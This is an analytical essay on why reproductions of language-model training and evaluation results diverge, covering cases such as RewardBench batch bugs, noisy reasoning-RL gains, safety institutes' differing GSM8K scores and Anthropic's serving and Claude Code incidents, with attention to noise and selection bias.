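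A maintainer checked the internal training log and confirmed that the script was right and the paper was wrong. By then, the user had retrained with 128 and reported that the result matched. Ai2 describes its published command as "(almost) the exact command" behind the model, and in this case it was close enough to reproduce the result.

The maintainer found a second cause. Ai2 had tested the model on MMLU with a prompt that asks for short reasoning before the answer. When the maintainer tested the released model with a prompt that contains several solved examples and asks only for a letter, its score was lower and close to the user's.

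These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the prompt caused the low MMLU score, retraining with a larger batch shouldn't have fixed it, unless the user also changed the prompt. Scoring both of the user's checkpoints with both prompts would have shown how much each cause contributed. Nobody reported results from a second training seed, so we don't know how closely a reproduction should match when every setting is right.

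Some reproductions try to repeat a finding rather than match an exact score. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from 2022 in which one AI gives feedback on another's answers, using Llama 3-8B instead of the original model of about 52 billion parameters. The share of successful attacks fell by 40.8% and helpfulness fell by 9.8%, the same trade-off Anthropic had found. A result this large could appear despite a few points of noise or a small bug, so this kind of success is weak evidence that the new code is correct.

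### How much of the RewardBench gap was noise?

RewardBench tests reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Its result is the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. One user tested the same model on the same data with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and got 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the investigation. Texts in a batch need equal lengths, so the software pads the short ones and may cut the long ones. Many reward models give their score at the marker that ends the text. For one model, the software had cut that marker off, so the score came from the wrong place. The maintainers switched off the cutting and moved the padding to the start of each text. They also found that the user had run the model with the wrong chat template.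 Their reruns, on 985 pairs, gave these results:

| Text preparation | Chat template | Batch of 1 | Batch of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wrong | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| Corrected | Wrong | 46.6% | 46.7% |
| Corrected | Right | 45.2% | 45.6% |

Interconnects concludes that the variation is mostly inherent in the models and the library, and that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable on most results. But the table indicates that most of the five-point gap between the two batch sizes came from a fault the maintainers could fix. Correcting the template used to prepare the text reduced that gap from 45 pairs to one. Other batch sizes differed by up to 1.4 points with the wrong template and 0.9 with the right one, which leaves about a point for rounding and similar effects.

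The maintainers' figures don't support their suggestion that better reward models, which put more distance between good and bad answers, should be less sensitive to this noise. The strongest model they reran had an average distance of 2.6 between preferred and rejected answers, and its result moved by 1.1 points across batch sizes. The user's model had a slightly negative distance, and its result moved by 0.9 points.

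The maintainers' simplest and most useful check in the investigation was to score five copies of the same text in one batch. A working model gave all five exactly the same score. A model built on DeBERTa, an older design, gave scores from −1.98 to −2.74 because the library mishandled batches for that design, without raising an error. A team can run the same check on any classifier it uses as a safety judge.

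### Published gains that disappeared

Noise was a more likely explanation in maths reasoning, where many groups had reported that a short round of RL improved a small model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, downloaded about 30 models and scored them all with the same software and hardware. They used ten evaluation seeds on the small tests and three on the larger ones. These are four of the results, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last three models all started from the first:

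| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the three Open-RS models. DeepScaleR improved on its starting point, and so did most models that other groups trained with SFT on worked reasoning.

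They show that the gains lie within the range of single runs of the starting model. That is a fair objection to a paper that reports one run, but it's too strict for averages of ten runs, whose standard errors are about a third of the standard deviation of single runs. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to sampling noise. But the gain was only 1.7 points on AIME'25, so STILL-3 may just suit the 30 AIME'24 questions.

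Some of their noise figures also need care. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, but with independent answers to 30 problems it can't exceed 9.1, so the larger figures are presumably ranges. When they ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME'24 scores differed by up to eight points. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of six, the highest and lowest scores from five identical clusters would typically differ by 4.4 points by chance. The hardware may well have had an effect, but it was probably smaller than eight points.

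These are all evaluation seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their results apply to the released checkpoints and not to the recipes used to train them.

### Three governments test one model

In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B on the maths benchmark GSM8K. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

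*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the official report of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the institutes resolved the difference between their results. They shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their scripts extracted answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

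The American and British scores have margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points, which the report doesn't define. They equal one standard error over GSM8K's 1,319 questions. On that reading, the original gap between Singapore and the US was more than six standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. The remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US is about two standard errors, and might be due to the UK's different worked examples or to chance.

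On another test, SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately varied the prompts. The test consists of questions about passages, some of which can't be answered from the text. The same model scored 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 82.7 with the US's detailed instructions and room to reason. A team that tidies the wording of its evaluation prompts during a refactor could see this kind of shift.

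The institutes and their partners have since moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two judge models and human annotators. Some of the original benchmarks used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, which made the tools' replies vary between runs, so the testers wrote fixed tools by hand. Their formula counts tasks that a technical failure made impossible to assess in the total but not as passes, so more technical failures mean a lower pass rate. A change to the agent software could therefore make a model look less safe without changing its behavior.

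The first joint test prompted a doctor turned AI safety researcher to study how much safety scores depend on test conditions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers about 63,000 observations of six models. It reports that a faulty pattern for extracting multiple-choice answers produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and only reading the raw answers alongside them exposed the fault.

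A change in answer format caused part of a second apparent safety problem in that study. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points when a program split each task among several model calls. The researcher traced 1,285 of those calls and found that the program nearly always dropped the answer options, which turned a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss. The answer format has large effects by itself. On BBQ, a test of social bias, five models gave safe answers 83.0% of the time with options and 99.2% without.

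### Running the reference twice

Few investigators check how much their reference run's results would vary if they repeated it. Tran and Dang did when they reproduced GPT-2 with their own training software. Over eight paired measurements, their run's loss on held-out text averaged 0.0608 lower than the reference's. Their two reference runs differed by only 0.0035 at step 2,000.

At step 2,000, the gap between the new software and the first reference was 0.0412. The two references differed by 0.0068 on average. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from a single point and the second is an average over eight. The references were further apart earlier in training, by up to 0.0147 at step 750. The gap at step 2,000 is about six times their average difference and nearly three times their largest.

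Two reference runs are still very few. The gap at step 2,000 is 12 times the difference between the references, but the test for one new run against several old ones gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.045 because two references leave only one degree of freedom. Tran and Dang also report no change of seed between the references, and runs with different seeds might vary more.

Tran and Dang think the most likely cause of the gap is that their run used 0.195% more data per step, but that is too little to explain it. At step 2,000, the extra data amounts to about four more steps. The loss was falling by roughly 0.0002 per step, so the extra data would lower it by only about 0.001. The two references also differed slightly in batch size, yet they stayed close together. The gap is therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown. Tran and Dang may not have searched longer for the cause because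 the difference was an improvement.

A later run in the same study comes closer to a refactor. Tran and Dang repeated the whole training with the same recipe file, but through a different programming interface to the same software. The final loss was 3.2598, compared with 3.2588 the first time. They needed the second reference to tell whether this difference of 0.0010 was small, and with it they could reasonably treat the two interfaces as equivalent. They had set no non-inferiority margin in advance, so they made this judgement after seeing the result.

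### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

The cases so far began with a bad score, but Anthropic has described two episodes in which users noticed a problem while its scores looked fine. The faults were in the systems that served the models or in the product around them, and the weights stayed the same.

The first episode ran from August to September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarises the three faults that Anthropic found:

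- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations.
- Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the choice of tokens, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the code that picks the most probable tokens triggered a hidden compiler bug, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

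The routing error shows how an average can hide a fault. According to notes on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak on 31 August, after a change to load balancing. If the error had cut the pass rate on affected requests by 20 percentage points, the overall pass rate would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points at the peak. No ordinary evaluation would detect the 0.16-point drop.

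Routing was also "sticky", meaning a user whose request went to the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore kept getting worse responses while others saw nothing wrong. An evaluation sent through one connection would probably have been affected throughout or not at all, so adding more prompts would not have helped much. Anthropic would have needed many separate connections, for the same reason that a team testing a recipe needs many training runs.

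Anthropic explained that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that makes an error and repairs it gets full marks on a test that grades only the final result. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to 5 August, but the company did not open the incident until early September.

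Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the faulty changes and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. According to Winsome Marketing, the company also acknowledged relying too much on noisy evaluations and promised more sensitive ones.

The second episode, in spring 2026, affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to stop long waits. Its tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened delays, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and it restored the old default on 7 April. The company had measured the loss correctly but misjudged how much users would accept.

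The second change contained a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save computation. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, a fixed set of short test prompts would never have triggered it, however many times Anthropic ran them.

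The third change added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The evidence for that drop is weaker than it looks, because it comes from one of many evaluations and Anthropic published no margin of error. The drop is more believable because it appeared in two models. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to delete a line of instructions, since doing so is easy and carries little risk. A team should ask for stronger evidence before abandoning months of work on its training code.

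Overlapping changes made both episodes harder to recognise. Each change affected different users at different times, and in 2026 Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it has added a waiting period and a gradual release. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version.

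### How often was the cause a fault?

| Case | Gap | Cause | Repeated runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr recipe | Not given | Wrong labels, scheduler bug | None |
| Zephyr-Gemma | 2.1 points out of 10 | Unknown | None |
| Zephyr with QLoRA | 4.5 points out of 10 | Unknown, batch size suspected | None |
| Tülu 3 DPO | "Big difference" | Misprinted batch size, different prompt | None |
| RewardBench | 5.1 points | Mostly text preparation | Several batch sizes |
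| Open-RS | Reported gains of 10–15% | Probably evaluation noise or settings | Ten evaluation seeds |
| Joint test, GSM8K | 6.5 points | Answer extraction, length limits | None |
| Scaffolding study | 48 points | Answer extraction | None for this gap |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 in loss | Unknown | Two reference runs |
| Claude, 2025 | Not given | Three serving faults | None |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 3% on one evaluation | One bug, two deliberate changes | None |

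Settings or faults explain seven of the 11 cases, noise probably explains much of one, and the other three have no established cause. Nobody retrained an alignment recipe with several seeds in any of these cases. Outside this list, Limozin and colleagues did so when they measured the OpenRLHF faults.

These cases are a selected sample, so a team shouldn't conclude from them that seven in 11 drops have a fault behind them. People open an issue when a score falls short. In March 2024, for example, a user reported on Hugging Face's page for the Alignment Handbook that its Constitutional AI models missed their published MT-Bench scores. People have no reason to write when their scores match, and little reason when a drop disappears on the second run.

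This selection can make faults look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 teams see a lower score, ten because of a fault and 90 because of noise alone. If half of the teams with a fault and one in 45 of the others publish what they found, readers will see five faults and two cases of noise. Faults would then make up 71% of published cases but only 10% of all cases.

Most published gaps of known size are also above three points, and gaps that large are more likely to have an identifiable cause. Smaller drops are more often noise, and when they aren't, the fault is harder to find.

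Selection can also hide faults. If a refactor lowers a safety score by two points and the team attributes the drop to chance, nobody investigates or writes a report. Anthropic found its faults because Claude has a very large number of daily users and some of them complained. If a model becomes slightly more willing to help with something dangerous, the people who notice are the ones who wanted that help, so they are much less likely to complain.
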